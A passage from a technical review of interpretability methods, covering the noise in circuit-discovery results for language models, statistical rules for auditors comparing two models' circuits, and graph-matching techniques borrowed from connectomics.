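| Greater-than, Llama base | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama base | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama base | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Agreement, Llama instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
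| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |

The within-model and between-model comparisons have to vary the data in the same way. Suppose an auditor finds that the base and instruct circuits for IOI overlap by 0.35. Bootstrapped circuits from the same model overlap by about as little (0.39 and 0.34), so by that comparison 0.35 is no sign of a difference between the models. Compared with the within-model overlaps for new datasets, 0.86 and 0.76, it would indicate a large difference.

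Oddly, resampling old prompts changes the circuits more than collecting new ones does. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with the sample while the general mechanism is more robust. Circuit quality may also contribute. On IOI, the base Llama's circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment, but on only 15% with new datasets. A noise floor measured on circuits that don't work may be a poor estimate of the noise in working circuits.

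The analyst's settings matter at least as much. For greater-than in the instruct model, Méloux and colleagues compared an EAP-IG circuit of 28 edges with another of 10, found by averaging the scores differently and using a different replacement value. The overlap was 0.086, which works out to three shared edges. On IOI, two variants of the method produced circuits of 6 and 9 edges with an overlap of 0.071, or one shared edge.

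Some of this instability exists even without approximation. When the researchers patched edges exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the average. Rankings based on such scores can easily change near the cut-off. The researchers tentatively propose requiring an average overlap above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples before calling a circuit stable. Only GPT-2 small's agreement circuit reaches that level in the table's bootstrap column.

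### Ways to reduce the noise

Better scoring removes part of it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose conductance-based edge attribution patching, or CEAP. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by a plain average of the gradients, as if the activation changed equally at every step. CEAP weights each gradient by the change that actually happens at that step:

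estimated effect ≈ g₁Δ₁ + g₂Δ₂ + … + gₘΔₘ

Here gₖ is the gradient at step k and Δₖ is the change in the activation during that step. Suppose an activation rises by 9 in the first step, where the gradient is 0.1, and by 1 in the second, where the gradient is 1.0. EAP-IG gives 10 × 0.55 = 5.5, whereas CEAP gives 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9. EAP-IG overstates the effect because it applies the second step's steeper gradient to half the change, although only a tenth occurred in that step.

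Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is the sum of several branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by how much patching each one would change the result, which EAP-IG doesn't always do. They tested CEAP on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task and comparing the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much, and their faithfulness was similar.

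Better scoring cannot help if a model uses different circuits for different prompts. In GPT-2 small, the templates for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group and almost not at all between them. Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. When comparing models, an easier problem to deal with is that their circuits may differ only because one model's sample contains more of a certain template.

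They also warn about measuring faithfulness on single prompts. For one agreement prompt, a circuit of 31 edges was off by 0.27 from the ideal faithfulness of 1, but a larger circuit was off by around 80. The larger error arose because the denominator of the faithfulness ratio, the full model's own change in behaviour, was close to zero on such prompts, not because the circuit had failed catastrophically. An auditor could run into the same problem with a fine-tuned model that has nearly stopped showing the unsafe behaviour. In that case, it is safer to report the raw performance difference alongside the ratio.

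Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, leave unstable parts out of the circuit instead. Their procedure repeatedly deletes a random share of the examples, runs any discovery method on the rest, and counts how often each component appears in the resulting circuit. Components that appear nearly always are in, those that appear almost never are out, and the procedure abstains on the others. This yields a guarantee: with 99.9% confidence, no combination of up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset would reverse a certified decision. The number of edits is

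r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

where τ is the required share of votes and p is the probability of deleting each example. For their main vision experiments, τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, which gives r = 1. A guarantee against ten edits at the same τ would require deleting about 94% of the examples in each run, so it is practical only with a large dataset.

The early tests were on image classifiers, and Anani and colleagues also report results for GPT-2 small. Certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 58% fewer edges on IOI and 75% fewer on greater-than. The guarantee covers only edits to the dataset, not a different corruption, metric or discovery method, and it cannot rule out a second circuit that does the same job.

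The abstentions are useful for comparing models. An edge that is certified as part of one model's circuit and certified as absent from the other's is a credible difference. If the procedure abstains on that edge in either model, the evidence is too weak to count the edge as a difference or a match.

A researcher can also measure the noise and subtract it. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) does this for image classifiers. It uses the alignment of circuits across domains, such as drawings and photographs, to predict how well a classifier generalises. On a dataset with 65 classes of office objects, subtracting the noise raised the rank correlation from 0.79 to 0.83. The noise was greater than on a simpler benchmark, partly because each class had fewer examples and partly because similar classes, such as backpacks and briefcases, had overlapping circuits.

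### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree on whether circuits that look different also behave differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues found different-looking circuits that did the same work, while Mahale found circuits that differed in both structure and behavior.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task in which the model should output D after "A B C D … A B C". They sorted words into four bands by how common they were in the training data, added a mixed control condition, and ran ACDC three times per condition in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits from different bands overlapped by only 0.366, but circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.385. The low overlap between bands is therefore not by itself evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently.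 Across the five models, the gap between same-band and different-band overlap ranged from 0.013 to 0.032, which was very small but statistically reliable in every model.

The researchers then tested whether these differences had any function. They added the edges found only in one band to the edges common to all conditions. This improved accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97% as much as on the band the edges came from. In the four larger models, edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Running a circuit on new data from the same band changed its accuracy by less than 2%, even when independent circuits shared as few as 21% of their edges.

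To check that the test doesn't always find the same function, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on the first token: copy an answer from the prompt, or recall it from a memorised table. Six models demonstrably used different components for the two rules. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and circuits for different rules by 0.211, compared with 0.141 expected from circuit size alone. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct, although it might miss a small difference in a large pretrained model.

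*CircuitSteer* (2026) gives a smaller example of harmless variation. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits from two samples of contrasting examples overlapped by 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy. The researchers used each circuit to build a steering vector, a direction added to the model's activations to change its behaviour. The vectors from the two samples were nearly the same, with cosine similarities of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy, because averaging over many features smooths out changes in individual edges.

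In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied the analysis instead of the input. Using GPT-2 small and the IOI task, Mahale combined different discovery objectives, replacement methods, corruptions, metrics, size thresholds, prompt variants and random seeds. Every option came from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%.

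Mahale also wrote code that converted each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour takes place and how many components it involves. The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen analyses give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here n is the number of analyses that give a particular statement, N is the total number of analyses, and the sum runs over all statements. The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of analyses, was that the behaviour comes from many components concentrated in early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, was that it comes from a few components in late layers.

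The circuits also seemed to function differently. They agreed on 60.3% of prompts about whether the answer would be right, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

### How far the designs explain the conflict

Differences in circuit size explain much of the low overlap. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one pruning threshold per model, so their circuits for a given model were similar in size, whereas Mahale's circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. The study's breakdown by size implies that in about 47% of all pairs, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other. Such a pair cannot overlap by more than 4%, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. A median overlap of 4% is therefore weak evidence that the analyses found unrelated mechanisms.

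Size also affects the filed statements. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell from 73.2% to 27.1%. Random circuits flipped more often, at 38.2%, so the real ones do carry information. But two analysts would still disagree more than a quarter of the time about whether the behaviour belongs mainly to early, middle or late layers.

Many of Mahale's circuits also performed poorly. Average accuracy ranged from 51%, close to chance, at the worst circuit size to 95% at the best. There is no reason to expect circuits that cannot do the task to fail on the same prompts. In the four larger Pythia models, by contrast, every circuit that Bayat Makou and colleagues compared recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy.

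The choice of method may account for part of this. ACDC tests each edge after removing others, while the EAP family, which Mahale used, scores edges separately. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits the same size as their ACDC circuits recovered only 2 to 15% of the accuracy in the four larger models.

Two circuits that each answer 95% of prompts correctly must agree on at least 90% of them, and kappa then depends only on whether their few errors coincide. It cannot show whether the circuits compute the correct answers in the same way. This makes Mahale's result hard to interpret. Mahale found kappa close to zero at every circuit size, including where the circuits worked well, and took this as evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable.

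The agreement figures in the copying study have the same limitation. Pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93% of prompts. Circuits with the same accuracies but unrelated errors would agree on roughly 79 to 92%. The evidence that those circuits share a mechanism therefore comes from the transfer experiments, not from this agreement.

The findings are compatible if settings matter much more than samples. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that, with settings fixed, new data changed a circuit's edges but not its function. In Mahale's study, the choice of prompt sample contributed almost nothing to the flip rate. Using the same metric throughout lowered the flip rate to 59.4%, more than fixing any other single setting did. Differences in design explain much of the conflict but not the remaining 27.1%. Transfer tests on only those of Mahale's circuits that can do the task would show whether the disagreement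 about layers reflects different mechanisms or different descriptions of the same one.

### When a circuit is stable enough to file

Mahale measured flips in filed statements because of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to submit technical documentation. This must include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret the system's outputs. A provider could offer a circuit as evidence for either, though the Act does not specifically require circuits. Such a filing has little value if a second competent analyst would derive a contradictory statement from the same system.

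The proposed test, which Mahale calls the filability criterion, is

π* ≥ 1 − α

where π* is the share of defensible analyses that yield the most common statement and α is the share of disagreement the regulator will tolerate. The filer has to list the defensible settings, with a citation for each, and publish the code that turns circuits into statements. With α = 0.20, the loosest tolerance in the study, at least 80% of analyses must agree. The IOI circuits reached 41.1%. Even the coarsest statement, which had only two possible versions, reached just 72.9%.

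With this criterion, a regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is right. But a provider can inflate π* by listing fewer alternatives or making the statement vaguer. The score also depends on how many analyses of each kind are counted. In Mahale's study, one of the four metrics supplied 52% of the usable analyses instead of the planned 25%, because the other three usually failed to yield a circuit. Methods with a common bias can also agree on the wrong answer. An auditor should treat the criterion as a minimum requirement for circuit evidence.

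### A decision rule for two models

To decide whether two models have the same circuit, an auditor can compare the overlap between models with the overlap within each. Suppose the auditor extracts ten circuits from each model, using a different sample of prompts each time and keeping the other settings fixed. This gives 45 pairs of circuits within each model and 100 pairs between them. The quantity of interest is the overlap deficit:

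D = (W₁ + W₂)/2 − B

W₁ and W₂ are the average overlaps within each model, and B is the average overlap between them. If the models differ by no more than the noise, D should be close to zero.

If D does not differ significantly from zero, the circuits may still be different, because differences are harder to detect with fewer or noisier circuits. With enough data, a statistically significant difference can be too small to matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues could reliably detect gaps of 0.013 to 0.032 that made almost no difference to function.

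The auditor should instead choose a margin, δ, before extracting any circuits. This is the largest deficit that the auditor is willing to treat as unimportant. The next step is to calculate a 95% confidence interval for D and compare the whole interval with the margin:

- If the interval lies entirely below δ, the circuits are the same within the margin.
- If it lies entirely above δ, they are different.
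- If it includes δ, the result is undecided.

To calculate the interval, the auditor should resample whole circuits rather than pairs, because pairs that share a circuit are not independent. A circuit drawn twice must not count as a pair with itself, since that pair would have an overlap of 1. Mahale found that such self-pairs made the intervals unusable for groups of two to five circuits, which is another reason to extract more than a handful.

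The three results below use invented numbers and a margin of 0.10.

| Invented case | W₁ | W₂ | B | D | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.06 | Same |
| Heavy fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.27 to 0.39 | Different |
| Noisy extraction | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.07 | −0.04 to 0.18 | Undecided |

Light fine-tuning produces a detectable difference, since the interval excludes zero, but the difference is too small to matter under the chosen margin. Heavy fine-tuning and noisy extraction give almost the same overlap between models, 0.38 and 0.39. The conclusions differ because the circuits in the noisy case barely agree with each other, even within the same model. More extractions would narrow the interval in the noisy case. But if W₁ and W₂ exceed the chance level by less than δ, the rule can hardly ever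 return "different", and the auditor needs a more stable extraction method.

δ has no general value, so it should be set using cases where the answer is known. The copying experiments suggest a plausible range: differences between word bands, which hardly affected function, produced gaps of at most 0.032, while the two deliberately separate rules produced a gap of 0.789 − 0.211 = 0.578. An auditor could calibrate δ the same way on the model under study, by fine-tuning one copy on harmless text and another to perform the task by a different method.

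The auditor should also repeat the comparison with another metric and another corruption that specialists would consider reasonable. If the result changes, the verdict should be "undecided", even if the individual intervals are narrow.

A verdict of "different" means that the extracted edges differ, but the copying study shows that different edges can perform the same function. The auditor can check for this by keeping the first model's list of edges intact in the second model, corrupting everything else, and comparing the performance with that of the second model's own circuits. The same rule applies, with the loss of performance in place of D and a separate margin set in advance. Like the overlap, this check requires a known pairing of components, which separately trained models lack.

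## Pairing components by their wiring: graph matching and connectomics

When the pairing between two models' components is unknown, graph matching can estimate it from the wiring. It searches for the pairing of nodes that makes the edges of the two graphs agree best. Neuroscientists use it to pair neurons between brains, and can often check the result against the neurons' shapes and positions.

### The objective

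A circuit can be written as an adjacency matrix, a square table with one row and one column per node. The entry in row i and column j of matrix A is the weight of the edge from node i to node j, or 0 if there is no such edge. Matrix B describes the other circuit in the same way. A permutation matrix P, with a single 1 in each row and column and 0 elsewhere, records which node of A goes with which node of B. The matrix PBPᵀ is then B with its nodes listed in the order of their partners in A, and the task is to

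minimise ‖A − PBPᵀ‖² over all permutations P

The double bars stand for the sum of the squared differences between the matrices' corresponding entries. If the edges are unweighted, this sum is the number of edges that appear in only one of the two circuits.

Take two invented circuits of four nodes each:

| Edge in A | Weight | Edge in B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| a→b | 3 | w→x | 1 |
| a→c | 1 | w→y | 3 |
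| b→d | 2 | x→z | 1 |
| c→d | 1 | y→z | 2 |

Both are diamonds, with an input at the top (a and w), an output at the bottom (d and z) and two routes between them. Pairing b with y and c with x matches every edge to one of equal weight, so the error is 0. Pairing b with x and c with y gives an error of (3 − 1)² + (1 − 3)² + (2 − 1)² + (1 − 2)² = 10. Without the weights, both pairings fit perfectly, and a matching program will return one of them even though the wiring gives no reason to prefer it.

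A difference in overall scale does less harm. Doubling all of B's weights raises the two errors to 15 and 35, but the same pairing still has the lower error. This helps when one model's edge scores are larger throughout.

Two four-node circuits have only 24 possible pairings, so a computer can try them all. Two circuits of 26 heads, the size of the IOI circuit, have about 4 × 10²⁶. If each pair of nodes had a fixed score, the Hungarian algorithm could still find the best overall pairing in time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes. But an edge has two ends, so the value of pairing b with y depends on the partners of a and d. This makes graph matching a quadratic assignment problem, which is NP-hard. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case efficiently, and most researchers believe none exists.

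### How FAQ finds an approximate match

In practice, researchers settle for a good pairing that may not be the best. A common choice is FAQ (Fast Approximate Quadratic), which Vogelstein and colleagues published in 2015. Fishkind, Adali and colleagues (2018), in *Seeded Graph Matching*, extended it to use known pairs, and they report that FAQ beat the algorithms its inventors compared it with on 94% of the benchmark problems. It relies on an expansion of the error:

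‖A − PBPᵀ‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2f(P), where f(P) = trace(AᵀPBPᵀ)

The first two terms are the same for every pairing, so minimising the error means maximising f. For a given pairing, f multiplies the weights of each pair of matched edges and adds the products. In the example, ‖A‖² and ‖B‖² are both 15. The right pairing has f = 15 and the wrong one has f = 10, so the errors are again 0 and 10.

The algorithm has four steps:

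1. Relax the problem by allowing fractional pairings, so that b can be 70% paired with y and 30% with x. P is now a doubly stochastic matrix: its entries are not negative, and every row and column sums to 1. The usual start spreads each node equally over all possible partners.
2. Calculate the gradient of f at the current P. This gives each possible pair a score for how fast f would rise if that pair had more weight. Treat the scores as fixed and use the Hungarian algorithm to find the best complete pairing, Q.
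3. Move from P towards Q, stopping where f is highest. Along this line f is a quadratic function of one variable, so a formula gives the stopping point. Return to step 2 until P settles; Fishkind and colleagues allow up to 20 rounds.
4. Choose the permutation closest to the final P, again with the Hungarian algorithm.

Steps 2 and 3 are the Frank–Wolfe method, a general way to optimise a function under linear constraints. At the equal start, the score for a pair depends only on how much total weight each node sends and receives. It is proportional to (out × out) + (in × in). Node b sends 2 and receives 3, as does y, so their score is 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 13. The full set for the example is:

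| | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 16 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| **b** | 8 | 5 | 13 | 9 |
| **c** | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| **d** | 0 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

The best complete pairing is a–w, b–y, c–x and d–z, which totals 40; the next best totals 36. f keeps rising along the whole path to the best pairing, from about 3.1 to 15, so the algorithm takes the full step and has the right answer after one round.

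Larger graphs take more rounds, and the search can stop at a pairing that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. *Graph Similarity Meets Optimal Transport* (Breitung, Gervens and Grohe, 2026) proves that the relaxed problem, finding the best fractional pairing, is NP-hard even when both graphs consist only of separate paths. It also proves that, for unweighted graphs of equal size, the best whole pairing has at most twice the error of the best fractional one. A near-perfect fractional fit therefore guarantees that a good whole pairing exists, but FAQ may not find it.

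### Seed pairs

Seed pairs are pairs of nodes that the researcher already knows correspond. The algorithm keeps them fixed and uses their edges to score the other possible pairs. If a–w and d–z are seeds in the example, the score for b–y is 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 13, because both nodes have strong edges from the input and to the output. The score for b–x is 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 5.

A few seeds can make a large difference. Fishkind and colleagues generated 50 pairs of similar random graphs, each with only 30 nodes so that the best pairing could be computed exactly for comparison. Their algorithm found the best pairing all 50 times with two seeds, but only 23 times without seeds. They also matched 1,382 English Wikipedia articles to their French versions using only the links between articles. About 1% of the matches were right without seeds, but with 50 seeds, more than half of the remaining articles matched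 correctly. Deleting those 50 articles instead of using them as seeds gave no appreciable improvement, so the gain came from the information in the seeds, not from having fewer articles to match.

The algorithm never revises a seed, so a wrong seed can cause errors in the rest of the match. *Seeded Graph Matching Via Joint Optimization of Fidelity and Commensurability* (Lyzinski, Adali and colleagues, 2014) offers an alternative that accepts uncertain seeds. This method places the nodes of both graphs as points in one space, with similar nodes and seed partners close together, and then pairs nearby points. It did worse than the fixed-seed method on tidy simulated graphs but better on the sparse wiring of a worm's nervous system.

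Researchers can also run the seeded algorithm many times from random starts and count how often each pair appears, which gives every node a ranked list of candidates. In one simulation by Fishkind and colleagues, even the exact best pairing got 2 of 1,500 nodes wrong, and in both cases the right partner was second on the list. The counts also help reveal ambiguity. In the unweighted diamond, b would be paired with x in about half the runs and with y in the other half.

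### Node attributes and unequal sizes

Wiring is rarely the only information available. A researcher can forbid pairs of different types, such as an attention head with an MLP block, or add a term that rewards pairs of similar nodes:

maximise f(P) + λ · trace(SᵀP)

Here S holds a similarity score for each possible pair, and λ sets how much those scores count relative to the wiring. The scores could be based on shape for neurons, or on attention patterns over the same prompts for attention heads. If attention patterns are used in the matching, the auditor cannot then cite their similarity as independent evidence for the match.

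Circuits also rarely have the same number of nodes. The smaller one can be padded with unconnected dummy nodes, but these match best with sparsely connected nodes, even when those nodes have real partners. Fishkind and colleagues instead code an edge as 1, a missing edge as −1 and anything involving a dummy as 0, so that a dummy doesn't affect the score, wherever it is placed. In their test on graphs of 300 and 400 nodes, plain padding matched the dummies to the sparsest group of 100 nodes, 75 of which had real partners, while the recoded version correctly matched them to nodes without partners.

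Matching is still less accurate when the graphs differ in size. When the French Wikipedia graph was 59 articles smaller than the English one, accuracy with 50 seeds was about 20%, compared with more than half for graphs of equal size. If one graph is much smaller than the other, a wrong pairing can score better than the true one. The recoding also assumes that an edge is either present or absent, so weighted circuits would need their own version.

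One-to-one matching also fails if a single head in one model does a job that several heads share in the other, as may happen with the larger Pythia models on the IOI task. The method by Lyzinski and colleagues can match one node to several. Fractional pairings can too, and they also work for graphs of different sizes.

### Matching neurons between nervous systems

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. *Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics* (Barsotti, Correia and Cardona, 2021) describes two ways to pair neurons across connectomes. Researchers can seed the matching with neurons paired by molecular identity, location and shape, or they can use the connections alone.

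The roundworm *C. elegans* provides a test with a known answer. Its neurons communicate through chemical synapses, which release neurotransmitters, and electrical synapses, which pass current directly. The two kinds of synapse form two networks over the same 279 neurons, so a perfect method would pair every neuron with itself. Fishkind and colleagues supplied 200 of the pairs as seeds, and their algorithm matched only about 13 of the other 79 neurons correctly (about 16%). Random pairing would get one right on average. Chen, Vogelstein and colleagues also found accuracy well above chance but far from perfect in *A Joint Graph Inference Case Study* (2018).

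The algorithm was much better at matching neurons by class (sensory neurons, motor neurons or interneurons) than at matching individual neurons. Part of that improvement is chance, since random pairing would get the class right about 35% of the time, given the class proportions in the study by Chen, Vogelstein and colleagues. Fishkind and colleagues conclude that the two networks resemble each other at the level of classes but not individual neurons. The low score for individual neurons may therefore reflect a real difference in wiring as much as a weakness of the method.

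Matching works far better between the left and right halves of a fruit fly larva's brain, which has about 3,000 neurons. *The connectome of an insect brain* combined FAQ with human judgement. The researchers began with 406 known left–right pairs as seeds, ran the matching from 50 random starts, and ranked candidate pairs by how often they appeared. They reviewed the candidates by hand, added the new pairs to the seeds, and repeated the process until they had found all the reasonable pairs.

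In *Tools for comparing connectomes*, a talk on this brain, Pedigo reports 80 to 85% agreement between pairs predicted from connectivity and an expert annotator's pairs. If the expert's pairs came partly from reviewing the algorithm's own suggestions, this figure is somewhat too high. About a third of the brain's connections cross from one side to the other, and ordinary matching ignores them. *Bisected graph matching improves automated pairing of bilaterally homologous neurons from connectomes* (Pedigo, Winding and colleagues, 2023) showed that including them improves accuracy if the crossing connections in the two directions are similar enough.

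The two halves of a brain grow from the same genetic programme, which may be why they match much better than the worm's two networks. Separately trained models have no such common origin, so matching them will probably work less well than the larval result suggests.

Researchers can now compare the whole brains of different adult flies. *Uncovering Sex Differences in the Drosophila Ventral Nerve Cord Through Connectome Alignment* calls accurate alignment a key component of such comparisons. When researchers can use shape as well as wiring, they can match nearly every neuron in some populations. *Comparative connectomics of Drosophila descending and ascending neurons* reports matches for 92 to 99% of the neurons that connect the brain to the nerve cord, across both sides of the body and three datasets.

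Individual connections are less consistent. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* compares two adult brain maps, FlyWire and the hemibrain, and finds that more than half of the connections in one do not reliably recur in the other. Most of these are weak. Connections strong enough to be highly reliable make up 7 to 16% of the total but contain 50 to 70% of the synapses. For matching model circuits, this suggests keeping the edge weights and relying mainly on the strongest edges, since counting shared edges gives a weak edge the same influence as a strong one.

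Some of the apparent variation between animals comes from the mapping process. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) compares the neurons that track a fly's heading in four connectomes, and finds that differences due to reconstruction are about as large as those between individual flies. Jaccard overlap between the edges of different flies ranged from 0.35 to 0.71. The two flies closest by this measure were not the closest by a measure based on the directions that the neurons represent. Circuit extraction raises the same two problems, because the extraction method can introduce differences and the choice of measure can change which circuits look most similar.

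### Testing for a difference without pairing nodes

Testing whether two networks differ does not require pairing their nodes. In *Valid Two-Sample Graph Testing via Optimal Transport Procrustes and Multiscale Graph Correlation*, Chung, Varjavand and colleagues (2019) compared the left and right mushroom bodies of a larval fly, which are centres for learning. One has 163 neurons and the other has 158. They gave each neuron coordinates that summarise its connections, then tested whether the two sets of points could have come from the same distribution.

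Each network's coordinates have arbitrary axes, so the clouds need aligning first. A common shortcut flips each axis until the medians have the same sign, which is unreliable when a median is close to zero. With three or more dimensions, the shortcut gave p-values between 0.001 and 0.038, which suggested that the hemispheres differ. (A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large.) A better alignment gave p-values of at least 0.95. The apparent difference arose because the shortcut had misaligned one axis.

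The absence of a significant difference does not prove that the sides are the same, and the answer also depends on what "the same" means. Pedigo, in *Tools for comparative connectomics*, tested the two sides of the whole larval brain against three definitions, with and without the Kenyon cells, which are the main neurons of the mushroom body:

| Definition of "the same" | All neurons | Without Kenyon cells |
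|---|---|---|
| Equal density of connections | p < 10⁻²³ | p < 10⁻²⁶ |
| Equal connection probabilities between groups of neurons | p < 10⁻⁷ | p < 10⁻² |
| Equal probabilities after adjusting for density | p < 10⁻² | p ≈ 0.51 |

The right side has more connections overall. Once the test accounts for that, the remaining difference is in the Kenyon cells. Pedigo also found no asymmetry when comparing only the strongest connections. Similarly, if fine-tuning strengthened every edge in a circuit by a similar amount, the circuit would differ from the original by one definition and match it by another, so an auditor should choose the definition before running the test.

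### Phantom alignment

Matching algorithms always return a pairing, and because they search for the best fit, the result tends to look good even if the graphs are unrelated. Suppose we shuffle diamond B's four weights among its edges, so that any resemblance to A beyond the shape is accidental. Once the inputs are paired and the outputs are paired, two pairings are possible. Across the 12 distinct arrangements of the weights, a pairing fixed in advance has an average error of 5.5, but choosing the better pairing for each arrangement lowers the average to 3. In 2 of the 12 arrangements the error is 0, so for circuits this small, shuffling alone produces a perfect match one time in six.

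Fishkind, Parker and colleagues (2021), in *The Phantom Alignment Strength Conjecture*, studied this effect in larger graphs. They define the alignment strength of a pairing as

1 − (disagreements under this pairing) / (average disagreements over all pairings)

Alignment strength is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a typical random pairing. In one experiment, the researchers generated graphs of 30 nodes in which each possible edge had a 50% chance of existing, and used 15 nodes as seeds. The best pairing between completely unrelated graphs had an average alignment strength of about 0.44. They solved these cases exactly, so a better algorithm would not stop unrelated graphs from appearing to align. When they made the graphs similar, the best pairing was usually the true one only if the correlation between the graphs exceeded about 0.44 as well. They conjecture that these two values generally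 coincide.

The phantom level falls as graphs grow. With n nodes, no seeds and half of all possible edges present, it was close to 1.47 × √(ln n / n), or about 0.12 for 1,000 nodes. The multiplier rose to 2.19 when 5% of the edges were present. Small, sparse graphs are therefore the most likely to match well by chance, and extracted circuits are usually small and sparse.

To find the phantom level for a comparison, Fishkind and colleagues recommend generating two unrelated random graphs with the same size, density and number of seeds as the real ones, then matching them with the same algorithm. The real match is credible only if it scores clearly higher than the random one. On the Wikipedia graphs, the gap between the real and random scores widened as more seeds made the match more accurate. For the worm's two networks, the gap stayed small even with 200 seeds, consistent with the match's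 poor accuracy. This check does not require knowing the true pairing.

The conjecture is unproven and covers graphs with at least about 300 unmatched nodes. It also partly fails when groups of nodes have different connection patterns, as the layers of a transformer do. In that case, the researchers suggest using random graphs that preserve the groups, much like the stricter null models for comparing edge overlap. Chance scores vary widely for small circuits, so one random comparison is not enough. An auditor could match 1,000 random pairs and report how many score as high as the real pair. If some true node pairs are known, a more direct test is to withhold a few of these seeds and check whether the algorithm recovers them.

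Scoring above the phantom level shows only that the wiring is similar. The XOR circuits P and Q have exactly the same wiring, but their gates compute different functions.

### Comparing whole graphs with kernels

A graph kernel is a function that scores how similar two whole graphs are, often by counting small patterns that both contain. It does not have to pair their nodes. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* computes its Circuit Alignment Score from such kernels and uses it to predict how well image classifiers generalise to new domains.

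The method extracts a circuit for each class of image in each of two domains. A kernel then compares every circuit from one domain with every circuit from the other, on a scale where identical circuits score 1. If Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between class i's circuit in one domain and class j's circuit in the other, then

score = average of Sᵢᵢ − average of Sᵢⱼ for i ≠ j

Suppose the circuits for dogs in photographs and in paintings have a similarity of 0.8, and those for horses 0.7. The similarities between dog and horse circuits are 0.3 and 0.2. The score is the average similarity within classes minus the average between classes, or 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. It falls if a class's circuit changes between domains, or if the circuits for different classes become more alike. We subtract the between-class average because all the circuits in a model may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to any class.

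The researchers tested 48 models, combining four architectures, four training methods and three types of regularisation (measures against overfitting). They trained each model on three domains and measured its accuracy on a fourth. The score's rank correlation with that accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.58 for CKA, a common measure of activation similarity. The result depended on the kernel. A kernel that counts small tree-shaped patterns reached 0.89 in a separate analysis, one based on optimal transport (the cost of moving one graph's nodes onto the other's) reached 0.82, and one based on random walks reached 0.75.

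The comparison with CKA is less decisive than it looks, because the researchers calculated CKA on numerical summaries of the circuit graphs rather than on model activations, as is normal. The score also had a rank correlation of only about 0.4 to 0.5 when calculated from a single training domain. The paper proves that the ranking becomes reliable as the number of domains grows, but the proof assumes that models with higher accuracy on new domains also have higher scores, which the experiments support but don't prove.

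A larger limitation for auditing is that the score compares one model's circuits across domains, not the circuits of two models. An auditor could adapt it by replacing classes with tasks and domains with models, then test whether one model's IOI circuit is more like the other model's IOI circuit than its greater-than circuit. The greater-than comparison would serve as a control, but the published results do not show whether this adaptation works. A high kernel score would also not show which heads correspond, which the auditor needs to know to test individual components.

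### What carries over to transformers

Transformers have an advantage over brains for graph matching because their layers have a fixed order. If two models have the same depth, the auditor can allow only pairs from the same layer. For GPT-2 small, this reduces the number of ways to pair all 144 heads from about 10²⁵⁰ to about 10¹⁰⁴. This assumes that both models perform the same computations at the same depth, which may not be true of separately trained models. A looser rule would allow pairs a few layers apart.

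If both models use the same vocabulary, their inputs and outputs are natural seed pairs. Heads whose function researchers have tested separately, such as previous-token heads, could serve as additional seeds, preferably treated as uncertain. Researchers can also measure every edge in both models as often as they like, whereas a connectome depends on tracing neurons through images. But no edges run between the two models, so they lack an equivalent of the connections between hemispheres that helped with the fly larva.

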